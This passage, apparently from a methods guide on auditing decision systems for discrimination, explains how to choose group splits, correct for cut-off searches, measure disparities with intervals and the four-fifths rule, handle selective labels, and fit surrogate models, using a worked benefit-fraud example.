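The standard test for a difference between two rates is the chi-square test, which measures how far the counts in a two-by-two table depart from what equal rates would produce. With a cut-off fixed beforehand, chance alone pushes the statistic above 3.84 in 5% of samples. Miller and Siegmund (1982), in *Maximally Selected Chi Square Statistics*, showed that this threshold is wrong if the analyst has chosen the cut-off to maximise the statistic, and they computed correct thresholds for large samples. Let b be the square root of the largest chi-square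 value, φ the standard normal density and ε the share of people at each end whom the search leaves out. If there is no real relationship, the probability of a value at least this large is approximately

φ(b) · (b − 1/b) · ln[(1 − ε)² / ε²] + 4φ(b) / b

An auditor who tries every age cut-off between the 10th and 90th percentiles and applies the ordinary 5% test, which requires a chi-square value of 3.84, would report a disparity in about 49% of cases where the agency ignores age completely. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor would have to require a value of about 9.3. The estimated size of the disparity is also unreliable, because the search tends to select cut-offs where chance has widened the gap.

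*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) shows this in real data. It tested whether the activity of a gene predicted survival in three groups of brain tumour patients. Gene activity did not predict survival when analysed as a continuous measurement. When each group was split at its best cut-off, two of the three gave significant results (p = 0.0041 and 0.0295), but correcting for the search raised these p-values to 0.094 and 0.498. The best cut-offs were also at very different points of the distribution, and in the third group high activity seemed to protect patients instead of harming them. Similarly, if the best age cut in an audit is 27 in one year's decisions and 51 in the next, or if the disadvantaged side changes, the search has probably found noise.

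Altman, in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (1998), wrote that searching for an "optimal" cutpoint "should be strongly discouraged" and that anyone who does it must correct the p-value. A search is easier to defend in an audit than in medical research, where the aim is a threshold that doctors can apply to new patients. An auditor may not know which group an agency treats worse, and a boundary taken from statute can miss that group, as the cut at 40 did. The risk is that the auditor reports the result of the search as if it were a test of a split chosen beforehand.

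### Weighing the disparity by group size

Searching for the largest disparity also tends to pick out very small groups, and few auditors would want to base their report on so few people. Suppose that 20 of the claimants born elsewhere come from the same country and that the agency selected 10 of them. Their selection rate is 50%, compared with 9.3% for everyone else, a disparity of nearly 41 points.

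Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, propose a criterion that takes size into account. For any division of the population into groups, they take each group's distance from the overall selection rate, square it, and average over people:

V = Σ π(g) · (s(g) − s)²

Here π(g) is the share of the population in group g, s(g) its selection rate and s the overall rate. The best division is the one with the largest V. With two groups, a share π in the first and a disparity Δ between them, the first group's rate is (1 − π)Δ away from the overall rate and the second group's is πΔ away on the other side. Hence

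V = π(1 − π)²Δ² + (1 − π)π²Δ² = π(1 − π)Δ²

The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the groups are equal in size and approaches zero when one of them is tiny. With Δ in percentage points, the three birthplace splits score as follows:

- Native-born / foreign-born: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0² = 0
- Neighbouring country / everyone else: 0.2 × 0.8 × 7.9² = 9.9
- Elsewhere / everyone else: 0.1 × 0.9 × 14.0² = 17.6

The criterion selects the last split, although its groups are the most unequal in size. The split that separates the 20 people from a single country scores only 3.3, even though its disparity is much larger.

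This does not remove the problem of false alarms. The chi-square statistic equals V multiplied by the number of people and divided by s(1 − s), and the last two quantities do not depend on the split. The two-way split with the highest V therefore also has the highest chi-square statistic, and the result needs the same correction.

For a continuous attribute, Shilova and colleagues' FairGroups method lays a grid over the attribute's range and tries every way of dividing the grid into a chosen number of unbroken intervals. Clustering the grid cells by selection rate is faster, but it guarantees unbroken intervals only if the rate rises or falls steadily along the attribute. In the age example, clustering into two groups would put people in their twenties together with those in their fifties. This grouping captures the pattern well but does not correspond to a single cut-off. The best single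 cut, at 30 or 50, has a V of 3.0, while three intervals with boundaries at 30 and 50 have a V of 9.0.

The main test of FairGroups concerned skin tone. Shilova and colleagues took 84,602 photographs of women from the CelebA collection of celebrity portraits and estimated skin tone with a proprietary algorithm. They then trained a model to predict whether annotators had labelled a woman "attractive", a label they chose for illustration because of its known bias. The model predicted the label less often for women with darker skin. With rates expressed as fractions, V was 0.078 for the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and 0.092 for six groups found by FairGroups. The square root of V is a typical distance between the rate for a person's group and the overall rate, so the improvement was from about 28 to 30 percentage points.

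The difference was larger with both lightness and hue. Four groups with boundaries from earlier research gave a V of 0.054, while four groups found by the search gave 0.084. The conventional boundaries identified one disadvantaged group, and the search found a second, which received the label about 20 points less often than average. The conventional group in the same part of the colour range had a near-average rate because it mixed disadvantaged people with others.

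The search maximises V, so a higher V on the data used for the search is expected. Better evidence comes from FFHQ, a second collection of 26,906 photographs. There, the six groups found on CelebA had a V of 0.090, almost as high as the 0.093 of groups fitted to the new photographs and well above the 0.079 of the Fitzpatrick scale. The boundaries were therefore not specific to the first sample. However, the same trained models made the predictions for both collections, so the result does not show that the boundaries would suit another decision process. The user must also choose the number of groups.

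### Measuring without a split

The simplest alternative is to report every group. When the three birthplace groups are kept separate, V is 23.8. The best two-way split accounts for 74% of this, while splitting people into native-born and foreign-born accounts for none of it. This percentage is a useful check on any two-way split because it measures how much of the variation between the recorded categories the split preserves.

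Small groups are the difficult case. New York City lets auditors leave a category out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Wang notes that American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the population nationally but 22% in Alaska, so the same rule can exclude a group in one place and include it in another. Simson and colleagues argue for keeping small groups and reporting how uncertain their rates are, which requires the intervals and tests that the next section describes.

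Statisticians can also stabilise a small group's rate by pulling it towards the overall rate. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, study this technique as a way of preparing data for prediction models:

smoothed rate = λ · (group's rate) + (1 − λ) · (overall rate)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the size of the group. If an auditor sets λ to n / (n + 50), where n is the number of people in the group, the 20 claimants with a selection rate of 50% get a smoothed rate of 21%. Smoothing reduces the risk of false alarms based on a few cases, but it also shrinks real disparities in small groups, which are the easiest to overlook. An auditor who smooths should also report the raw counts.

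For continuous attributes, researchers often measure dependence with the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or maximal correlation. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, define it as the highest linear correlation obtainable between any transformation of one variable and any transformation of the other. It is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if they are strictly dependent. With categories, the calculation starts from a matrix with the entries

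Q(j, k) = P(j, k) / √(P(j) · P(k))

where P(j, k) is the share of people with value j of the attribute and decision k. The coefficient is the second-largest singular value of this matrix, and when the decision is yes or no it reduces to √(V / (s(1 − s))).

In the age example, the ordinary correlation between decade and selection is zero, because the high rates at the two ends balance each other. The maximal correlation is √(0.0009 / 0.0819), or 0.10. Grari and colleagues constructed a similar case with home insurance, making a home's floor area depend on the policyholder's age along a curve so that the linear correlation between the two was zero. A neural network trained to predict costs produced prices that also varied with age along a curve, while their linear correlation with age stayed close to zero.

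In a report, the coefficient can make a disparity sound negligible. A value of 0.10 describes an agency that checks some age groups twice as often as others. The coefficient also doesn't show who is affected, which is the reason Shilova and colleagues give for forming groups. With continuous data it can be hard to estimate, because the calculation involves a search over transformations. On a dataset of fewer than 2,000 American communities, three estimators gave values of 0.53, 0.73 and 0.73 for the same model. Grari and colleagues considered none of the estimates fully reliable, and as a further check they divided people into 50 equal groups and compared the averages.

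Tree methods offer a way to find the affected groups without binning the attribute first. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a technique that psychologists use to detect test questions that are unfair to some test-takers. The more successful of his two versions sorts people by the attribute and keeps a running total of how far each person's value departs from the average. If the attribute is irrelevant, the total wanders around zero. If it matters, the total drifts away, and the furthest point is the best place to split. The test statistic is

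S = max over i of |Σ (R(j) − R̄)| / (σ√n)

where the sum runs over the first i people, R(j) is the value for person j, R̄ the average, σ the standard deviation and n the number of people. The 5% threshold is 1.36, and it already allows for the fact that the maximum could occur anywhere. FairTree then repeats the procedure within each part of the split and with other attributes, correcting for the number of attributes tested.

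Debelak applies the test to the errors of a prediction model, but an auditor can use the same running total on selection decisions. In the age example, the agency selected 240 people in their twenties, 60 more than the 180 expected at the average rate of 9%, so the total is +60 at age 30. It returns to zero at 40, reaches −60 at 50 and ends at zero. Dividing 60 by √(8,000 × 0.09 × 0.91) gives 2.3, well above the threshold, and the extremes at 30 and 50 are the true boundaries. The cut at 40 missed the disparity because the running total is zero there.

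In Debelak's simulations with no real difference between groups, this version raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of samples. He compared it with SliceLine, an existing program that requires categorical variables. At its default setting, SliceLine detected nothing in any simulation. At a more sensitive setting, it raised a false alarm in 94% of samples of 100 people and 26% of samples of 500. Debelak also simulated samples of 600 teenagers with a real difference below age 15. FairTree detected this difference in every sample. SliceLine, for which he had divided age into quarters, detected it in 7% of samples at the more sensitive setting.

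Binning also led to a wrong result in Debelak's example with real census data. He added an error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25. When he grouped ages by decade before running FairTree, it put the break at 35 instead of 25.

With 500 people per sample, FairTree detected a moderate difference in 91% of samples when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32% when it had 50. When Debelak simulated essays in which boys and girls preferred different topics, and a model underrated essays on only one topic, FairTree identified the right attribute in 66% of samples. A significant split on age may therefore reflect something else that varies with age, and identifying it is a task for decomposition.

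### The case against fixed categories

All of these methods except maximal correlation produce groups, and some critics object to the groups themselves. *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* (2025) argues that machine learning has adopted racial categories from the American census that make little sense in Europe, erase people of mixed race and treat a social construction as a fixed trait. It recommends that researchers stop using race as a categorical variable and instead record the characteristics that drive discrimination in a given place, such as skin tone, language or nationality, chosen with the affected communities.

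Wang's examples support part of this criticism. Dividing Americans into Black and White leaves out 11% of the population, and dividing them into men and women leaves out 1–2%. The people left out cannot all be handled in the same way, because counting a person of mixed race in two groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. People within a single category, such as disabled people, can also have little in common.

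The benefit data have similar weaknesses. A claimant born in the country to foreign parents counts as native-born, although an investigator who reacts to foreign-sounding names may treat that person as foreign. The same kind of cancellation may also occur within "elsewhere" as within "foreign-born". If the agency selected 40% of 400 people from one region and 10% of 600 from another, the rate for the whole group would still be 22%.

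Courts and statisticians still need some categories. Wang criticizes how researchers use them but accepts that testing whether a model is legally discriminatory requires a limited number of analyses along legally protected attributes. Calculating a selection rate also requires a defined set of people to count. The alternatives that the position paper suggests need categories as well, since nationality and language are themselves categories, and Shilova and colleagues had to divide skin tone into groups before they could say who was at a disadvantage. Without any category for origin, no audit could have found the disparity in the Dutch student-finance agency's home visits.

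The criticism is more useful as advice on choosing categories, which should reflect the suspected mechanism as well as the statute. If an auditor suspects that investigators react to names, the auditor should group people by how their names are perceived and also report results by birthplace.

### A working rule

An auditor should write down the split and the reason for it, such as a statute, a complaint or an instruction to staff, before looking at selection rates by group. For a continuous attribute without a legal boundary, three or more groups at fixed percentiles are safer than two. If the suspicion of a disparity came from a table of last year's decisions, someone has in effect already searched those data, so the auditor should test the split on decisions from another period.

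When there is no good reason to prefer any split, the auditor can search for one, but should first set aside part of the records. In the benefit example, the auditor could divide the 10,000 claimants into two random halves, find the split with the highest V in one half and measure the disparity in the other. The ordinary tests and intervals apply to the second half because it was not used in the search. For attributes with several unordered categories, Debelak similarly uses half of the data to order the categories and the other half for the test. If there are too few records to divide, the auditor can use all of them with a corrected threshold such as Miller and Siegmund's, and should state that the estimated disparity is probably too large.

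Whichever split the auditor chooses, the report should include a table showing the number of people and the number selected in every original category, including people whose group is unknown. If privacy requires merging small categories, the report should state which categories were merged. Readers can then calculate the disparity for any other split and see that the 9.4% for foreign-born claimants is an average of 3.1% and 22.0%.

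## Measuring the disparity and its uncertainty

In the benefit data, the agency selected 220 of the 1,000 claimants born elsewhere (22%) and 720 of the other 9,000 (8%), a disparity of 14 percentage points. Chance may have affected this figure even if the auditor chose the split in advance. How large the disparity looks also depends on which rates the auditor compares and how.

### The difference and its interval

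The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error. For a difference between two selection rates s₁ and s₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂)

The standard error of the difference here is 1.34 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 11.4 to 16.6 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true disparity in about 95% of samples. With a tenth of the records (22 of 100 and 72 of 900), the disparity is still 14 points, but the interval runs from 5.7 to 22.3. About 95% of the variance comes from the smaller group, so adding records to the larger group of 9,000 would barely narrow the interval.

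When an auditor has every decision from a given year rather than a sample, the interval describes the chance in the process itself, such as which claimants happened to apply and whose file an investigator happened to open. It does not account for errors in group membership or for a search over possible splits.

To test whether chance alone could explain the disparity, the auditor divides it by the standard error that would apply if both groups had the overall rate s:

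z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A z-value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The full data give 14.4, and a tenth of the records gives 4.6. A value within ±1.96 does not show that the groups are treated equally. For that, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Native-born and foreign-born claimants both have a rate of 9.4%, and they pass easily because the interval is about ±1 point. With a hundredth of the records, the interval would be about ±10 points, and the auditor could not conclude that the rates differ or that they are equivalent.

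These formulas assume that each record is a separate decision. If some people appear several times, the interval will usually be too narrow. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used hospital data with 19,938 stays by 13,998 patients. They calculated the interval with the bootstrap, resampling patients rather than stays 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting disparities. The simple formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If an agency selected none of 20 people, the formula would give that group's rate an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 16%.

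### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

Claimants born elsewhere were 2.75 times as likely as everyone else to be checked (22% against 8%). But their chance of not being checked was 0.85 times everyone else's (78% against 92%), which passes the four-fifths rule, the best-known threshold for a disparity, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

The rule comes from guidelines on employment tests and other selection procedures that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. In the EEOC (2024) edition, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes this as a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. The guidelines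 were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in June 2026. However, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November that would rescind its part of them.

A group's impact ratio for not being selected can fall below 0.8 only if the agency selects more than 20% of that group. An agency could check 19% of one group and nobody in another and still meet the 0.8 threshold. The EEOC foresaw this problem, and its document includes the example of a hypothetical employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic White applicants. The ratio of 90% to 96% is 0.94, but the enforcement agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

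The four-fifths rule tends to raise false alarms when numbers are small. Suppose an employer hires 20% of applicants regardless of group, and two groups of 50 apply. By chance alone, one group's hiring rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published soon after the guidelines, found that the rule can produce large statistical errors, both false alarms and missed disparities. The guidelines make an exception for small numbers. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the White rate, so the agencies would not act on these figures alone.

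The EEOC preferred a rule of thumb to significance tests because a test on a small sample often fails to confirm even a large real difference. An auditor can combine the advantages of both by putting an interval around the ratio. In the benefit data, the interval for the ratio of 0.85 runs from 0.82 to 0.88. With a tenth of the records it would run from 0.76 to 0.94, so the true ratio could be below the 0.8 needed to pass. The guidelines also compare each group with the most favoured one, which here is claimants from the neighbouring country. The ratio for that comparison is 0.805, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.83, and five more checks on claimants born elsewhere would have turned the pass into a fail.

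### Whom to count

A selection rate also depends on who is in the denominator. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) gives the example of women hired as firefighters for Brooklyn. An auditor could compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and the results may differ.

Job applicants are usually a better base than residents, but the term "applicant" needs a definition. The EEOC counts anyone who has indicated an interest in the job and leaves out people who withdraw voluntarily. If an employer's requirements deter members of one group from applying, the selection rates will look more equal than they should.

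Comparing the make-up of two workforces is weaker still, because it leaves out who applied and who was turned down. In a 1989 case described by the Office of Legal Counsel, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery staff were nonwhite and most staff in other jobs were White. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not sufficient evidence and required the workers to identify the hiring practice responsible.

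Suppose the benefit agency never checks small claims, and that 500 claimants born elsewhere and 2,500 others have claims large enough to be checked. Among these people, the selection rates are 44.0% and 28.8%. The difference is slightly larger than before, at 15.2 points, but the ratio falls from 2.75 to 1.53. Both bases are legitimate. If the auditor suspects the investigators, the base should be the people they could have checked. If the auditor suspects the exemption for small claims, the base must include everyone it exempts, or the audit will miss its effect.

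### Selection rates or error rates

An agency could defend unequal selection rates by arguing that fraud is more common in one group. Error rates address this argument directly, but the agency usually can't calculate them because it learns the truth only about the people it checks, a problem known as selective labels. Medical researchers have long studied the same problem under the name verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when only patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

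Error rates calculated from the checked cases alone are meaningless because everyone in that subset was selected. The false positive rate is therefore 100% for both groups, and the disparity is zero by construction. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves the equivalent result for lending: the gap in approval rates between creditworthy applicants of two groups is always zero if the lender counts only people it approved. Selection rates don't have this problem because they don't depend on the true outcomes.

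What the auditor can do is calculate a range. Suppose that 30% of the checks in each group uncover fraud.

| Group | Checked, fraud | Checked, honest | Not checked | False positive rate, no fraud among the unchecked | False positive rate, 30% fraud among the unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born elsewhere | 66 | 154 | 780 | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| Everyone else | 216 | 504 | 8,280 | 5.7% | 8.0% |

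If the agency's checks are at least as good as picking people at random within each group, fraud among the unchecked is between 0% and 30%. The disparity in false positive rates is then between 8.5 points (16.5 − 8.0) and 16.3 points (22.0 − 5.7). Without that assumption, each group's rate could be as high as 100%, and the range would be too wide to be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly considers every admissible possibility for the missing outcomes. It warns that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes alone may be overstated where it matters most.

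Another option is to predict the missing outcomes with a model. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the error this introduces. Let r be the share of a group whose outcome is unknown and ε the model's average error for those people. The estimated gap between groups 1 and 0 in the rate of the outcome is then off by

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

If a model overestimates fraud by 5 points among unchecked claimants born elsewhere and is right about the others, it will overstate the gap in fraud rates by 0.78 × 5, or 3.9 points. A model trained on past checks is most likely to make errors about the kinds of people the agency rarely checked.

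Random checks are more reliable. If the agency checked 200 randomly chosen claimants from the 780 and found fraud in 20, the interval for the fraud rate among unchecked claimants would be about 7% to 15%. That would narrow the range for the false positive rate among claimants born elsewhere from 16.5–22.0% to about 17.4–18.8%.

### Many groups and small groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the process treats everyone alike (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses a 0.25% level. Comparing only the highest and lowest groups has the same problem, because the auditor has picked the most extreme pair. With ten equally large groups and no real differences, an ordinary test of that pair would be significant in about 60% of audits.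 A correct test requires a z of about 3.2 instead of 1.96.

Many audits leave out small groups. The EEOC requires regular calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force or of the applicants, and Zhang and Chu include a group only if it has at least 100 records, plus 30 positive and 30 negative cases for error rates. Such minimums prevent false alarms but can discard strong evidence. For example, the agency selected 10 of the 20 benefit claimants from a single country. If their true selection rate were the same as everyone else's, the chance of 10 or more selections would be about 4 in a million, or about 1 in 5,000 after correcting for testing 50 countries.

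Pooling several years or offices is another remedy the guidelines allow, but it can take a lot of data. In the EEOC's example of 16 hires out of 80 and 3 out of 20, the same rates would have to continue for 15 years before the difference became significant. Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose an agency checks 20% of all claimants one year and 5% the next, while one group grows from 100 to 300 people and the other stays at 900. The pooled rates are 8.8% for the growing group and 12.5% for the other, although the agency checked both groups at the same rate each year. The auditor should therefore calculate the difference within each year and average the differences.

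Combining attributes such as race and sex creates more small groups. The EEOC does not require comparisons for subgroups such as Black women, because it considers a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But it can happen. If an employer hires 60% of White men and Black women but 40% of White women and Black men, and the four groups are equal in size, the hiring rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

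*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness across such combinations, proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling variation cannot explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For claimants born elsewhere, it is 11.4 points with all the records but 5.7 with a tenth of them. The measure keeps noise out of a comparison of many groups, but it shouldn't replace the estimated disparity in a report, because an organisation could improve its score by keeping fewer records.

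### When metrics disagree

Different measures can give different verdicts on the same system even when there is no sampling error. The overall selection rate of a group with fraud rate p is

s = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Suppose an agency catches 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly selects 5% of honest ones in each of two groups. If the fraud rates are 20% and 5%, the selection rates will be 16.0% and 7.8%, even though the error rates are equal. With this difference in fraud, the agency could equalise the selection rates only by making its error rates unequal.

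Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure how much fairness metrics disagree in face recognition. He divided the people in a public photograph collection into four groups by the first letter of their name and compared the groups' accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. His disagreement index, which is 0 when the metrics agree perfectly, was 1.10–1.14 for one model and 0.99–1.05 for another. He interprets these values as substantial disagreement.

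This is weak evidence. All three metrics rank the four groups in the same order in the rates he prints, with accuracy falling from 0.90 to 0.83 as false positives rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and false negatives from 0.03 to 0.06. His formula gives 0.91 for those rates if high accuracy and high error rates both count as high values, but only 0.02 if accuracy is first reversed so that high always means worse. Much of the reported disagreement may arise because high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad.

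Zhang and Chu give a clearer example. They had a language model with 24 billion parameters predict from census records whether people were employed, and compared its results for men and women. They allowed gaps of up to 0.05 in selection rates and in error rates. In one configuration, the model failed on selection rates, with a gap of 0.0516, and passed on error rates, with a gap of 0.0464. An auditor free to choose the metric after seeing these figures could have reported either a pass or a fail.

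### Whether the same audit gives the same result

The main subject of Zhang and Chu's study is how the computer's arithmetic affects an audit. Computers round numbers, and faster hardware settings round them more coarsely. If a person's score s is close to the threshold t, a rounding error δ can move it to the other side. This is possible only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

Zhang and Chu kept the trained models, records, thresholds and audit code the same and changed only how the models were run. They used four public datasets (income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission), three kinds of conventional model and two language models. They ran the experiments on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

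Changes in arithmetic alone had little effect. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, careful 32-bit arithmetic changed none of 204,204 decisions compared with a 64-bit reference. A faster setting called TF32 changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another, and the two sets of people affected only partly overlapped. No audit verdict changed under the tests planned in advance, but when Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just over 0.05, which changed the verdict from pass to fail.

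The compressed formats that companies use to run models cheaply had larger effects. An 8-bit format changed up to 4.1% of the smaller model's decisions on a dataset. In the employment audit, it raised the larger model's selection rate from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap in selection rates between men and women from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model passed a test it had failed at full precision. But when Zhang and Chu made the 8-bit version select the same number of people as the full-precision version, the gap was 0.0541 and the model failed again, so most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people.

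Sampling error was usually the larger problem. The original gap of 0.0567 had a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.070, so the data had not established whether the true gap exceeded 0.05. The data were also inconclusive for every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the thresholds fixed in advance. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the organisation under audit, list the acceptable configurations beforehand, run the model at least twice in each, and report the range of results separately from the confidence interval. If the verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor should test the one the organisation uses. A points rule that adds whole numbers gives the same total on any computer, so its auditor can skip this step.

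## Fitting and checking a surrogate of the decisions

Anyone who reads a points rule can see why it selects one person and not another. Most decision processes are harder to read, because a company keeps its model secret or staff decide case by case. An auditor can then fit a surrogate, a model that predicts the decisions from the records behind them, and study that instead. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the real decisions or scores. Auditors can measure a disparity without a surrogate, but a surrogate helps to show how the decisions depend on the records, and auditors can use its predictions to calculate average marginal effects.

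### When to test the system itself

If the process is software that accepts new inputs, test cases are better evidence than a surrogate because they show how the real system responds. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes such matched tests as the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. They are also laborious, since the auditor may need dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and must repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

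An auditor can also start from real records. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes two queries per decision. Let s(x) be the system's score for a person's record x, and let x′ be the same record with the protected attributes and their close proxies set to the values of the favoured group. The shift is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

If the two scores fall on different sides of the system's threshold, the protected attributes changed the decision. Barach applied this test to a model that predicts high incomes from American census data. The attributes changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of people missed a favourable decision because of them. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these people, compared with 6% when the reviewer chose cases by group.

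Barach trained the audited models and included race or sex among their inputs, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial systems. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor does not list. Reversing every changed decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours, which Barach had counted as merit, also differ between men and women.

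System owners may worry that an outsider who sends enough queries could copy their model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, suggest that the auditor submit people in pairs, one from each group, and that the owner return only the difference between the two decisions: 1, 0 or −1. The average over random pairs is the disparity. In the benefit data, only the claimant born elsewhere is selected in 20.2% of random pairs (0.22 × 0.92), and only the other claimant is selected in 6.2% (0.78 × 0.08). The difference is the 14.0-point disparity. A bias probe then averages the answers for pairs with particular ages or incomes, which shows where the disparity is largest but not that age or income causes it.

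Ajarra and Basu also give two reasons for an auditor with query access to hesitate before building a surrogate just to measure a disparity. Reconstructing a model takes more queries as the model becomes more complex, but estimating the disparity directly does not. A reconstruction made without regard to groups may also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

Surrogates are needed when nobody can submit new cases. This is usually so when staff make the decisions, and it may also happen because an agency has switched off the software that made last year's decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to a system's outputs on existing data but does not always let them obtain outputs for new cases.

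### Fitting the surrogate

The auditor first chooses whether the surrogate will predict the score or the decision. A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision, because it separates people just below the threshold from those far below it. But a surrogate of the score covers only the scoring. At the Dutch student-finance agency, it would have missed the large disparity that arose when staff chose whom to visit. To fit the surrogate, the auditor minimises squared error for a score and log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, for a decision.

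The surrogate's inputs should be those that the process had at the time of the decision. If investigators correct income records while checking claims, a database exported a year later will show corrections mainly for the people they checked, and a result of selection will appear in the surrogate as its cause. It is also safer to record that an entry was missing than to fill it in. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) examines intensive-care records in which staff had usually not taken one oxygen measurement for healthier patients, and someone had later filled the gaps with the average, 332. Some models fitted to these records showed the risk of death falling sharply at exactly 332.

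Whether to include the protected attribute in the surrogate depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Suppose the benefit agency's records also show whether a claimant's income is irregular, meaning it changes from month to month.

| Claimants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born elsewhere, irregular income | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Born elsewhere, regular income | 400 | 40 | 10% |
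| Everyone else, irregular income | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |
| Everyone else, regular income | 7,200 | 360 | 5% |

Irregular income is more common among claimants born elsewhere (60% against 20%), and the agency selects people with irregular incomes more often. A surrogate without birthplace shows how much of the disparity the agency would produce if it looked only at income. A surrogate with birthplace also shows whether the agency treats people with the same kind of income differently depending on where they were born. The auditor should fit both, even if the organisation says it never uses birthplace.

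The next step is to choose a type of model. The usual types differ in the patterns they can represent and in how easy they are to read.

| Model | How it predicts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Adds one weight per variable | Works with few records | Misses curves and jumps |
| Additive model | Adds one curve per variable | Each curve can be plotted | Misses combinations unless the auditor adds them |
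| Decision tree | Asks a series of yes-or-no questions | Reproduces rules with thresholds | Can change a lot when the data change a little |
| Boosted trees | Adds up many small trees | Can represent curves, jumps and combinations | Needs a second method to explain it |

The first two have the same structure. An additive model for a decision takes the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

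where p is the probability of selection and each h is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Additive models also differ in how they draw the curves. Those built from small trees can represent a sudden jump, such as an age limit in a rule, while those built from smooth curves blur it. A sensible approach is to fit a simple model and boosted trees side by side. If the boosted trees predict no better, the simple model is probably adequate for the recorded variables.

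The auditor then tests the surrogate on cases it was not fitted to, since a flexible model can memorise the decisions used to fit it. Setting aside 30% of the benefit data would leave about 300 claimants born elsewhere for testing, and the interval around their disparity would extend almost 5 points on each side. Cross-validation makes better use of small groups. The auditor divides the records into five parts, fits the surrogate to four and uses it to predict the decisions in the fifth, and repeats this until every claimant has a prediction from a model fitted without their case.

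### Distill-and-Compare

The best-known audit method of this kind is *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018). Distillation means training a simple model, the student, to imitate a more complex one, the teacher. Tan and colleagues assumed that the auditor cannot query the scoring system but has a dataset of people's characteristics, their risk scores and what later happened to them.

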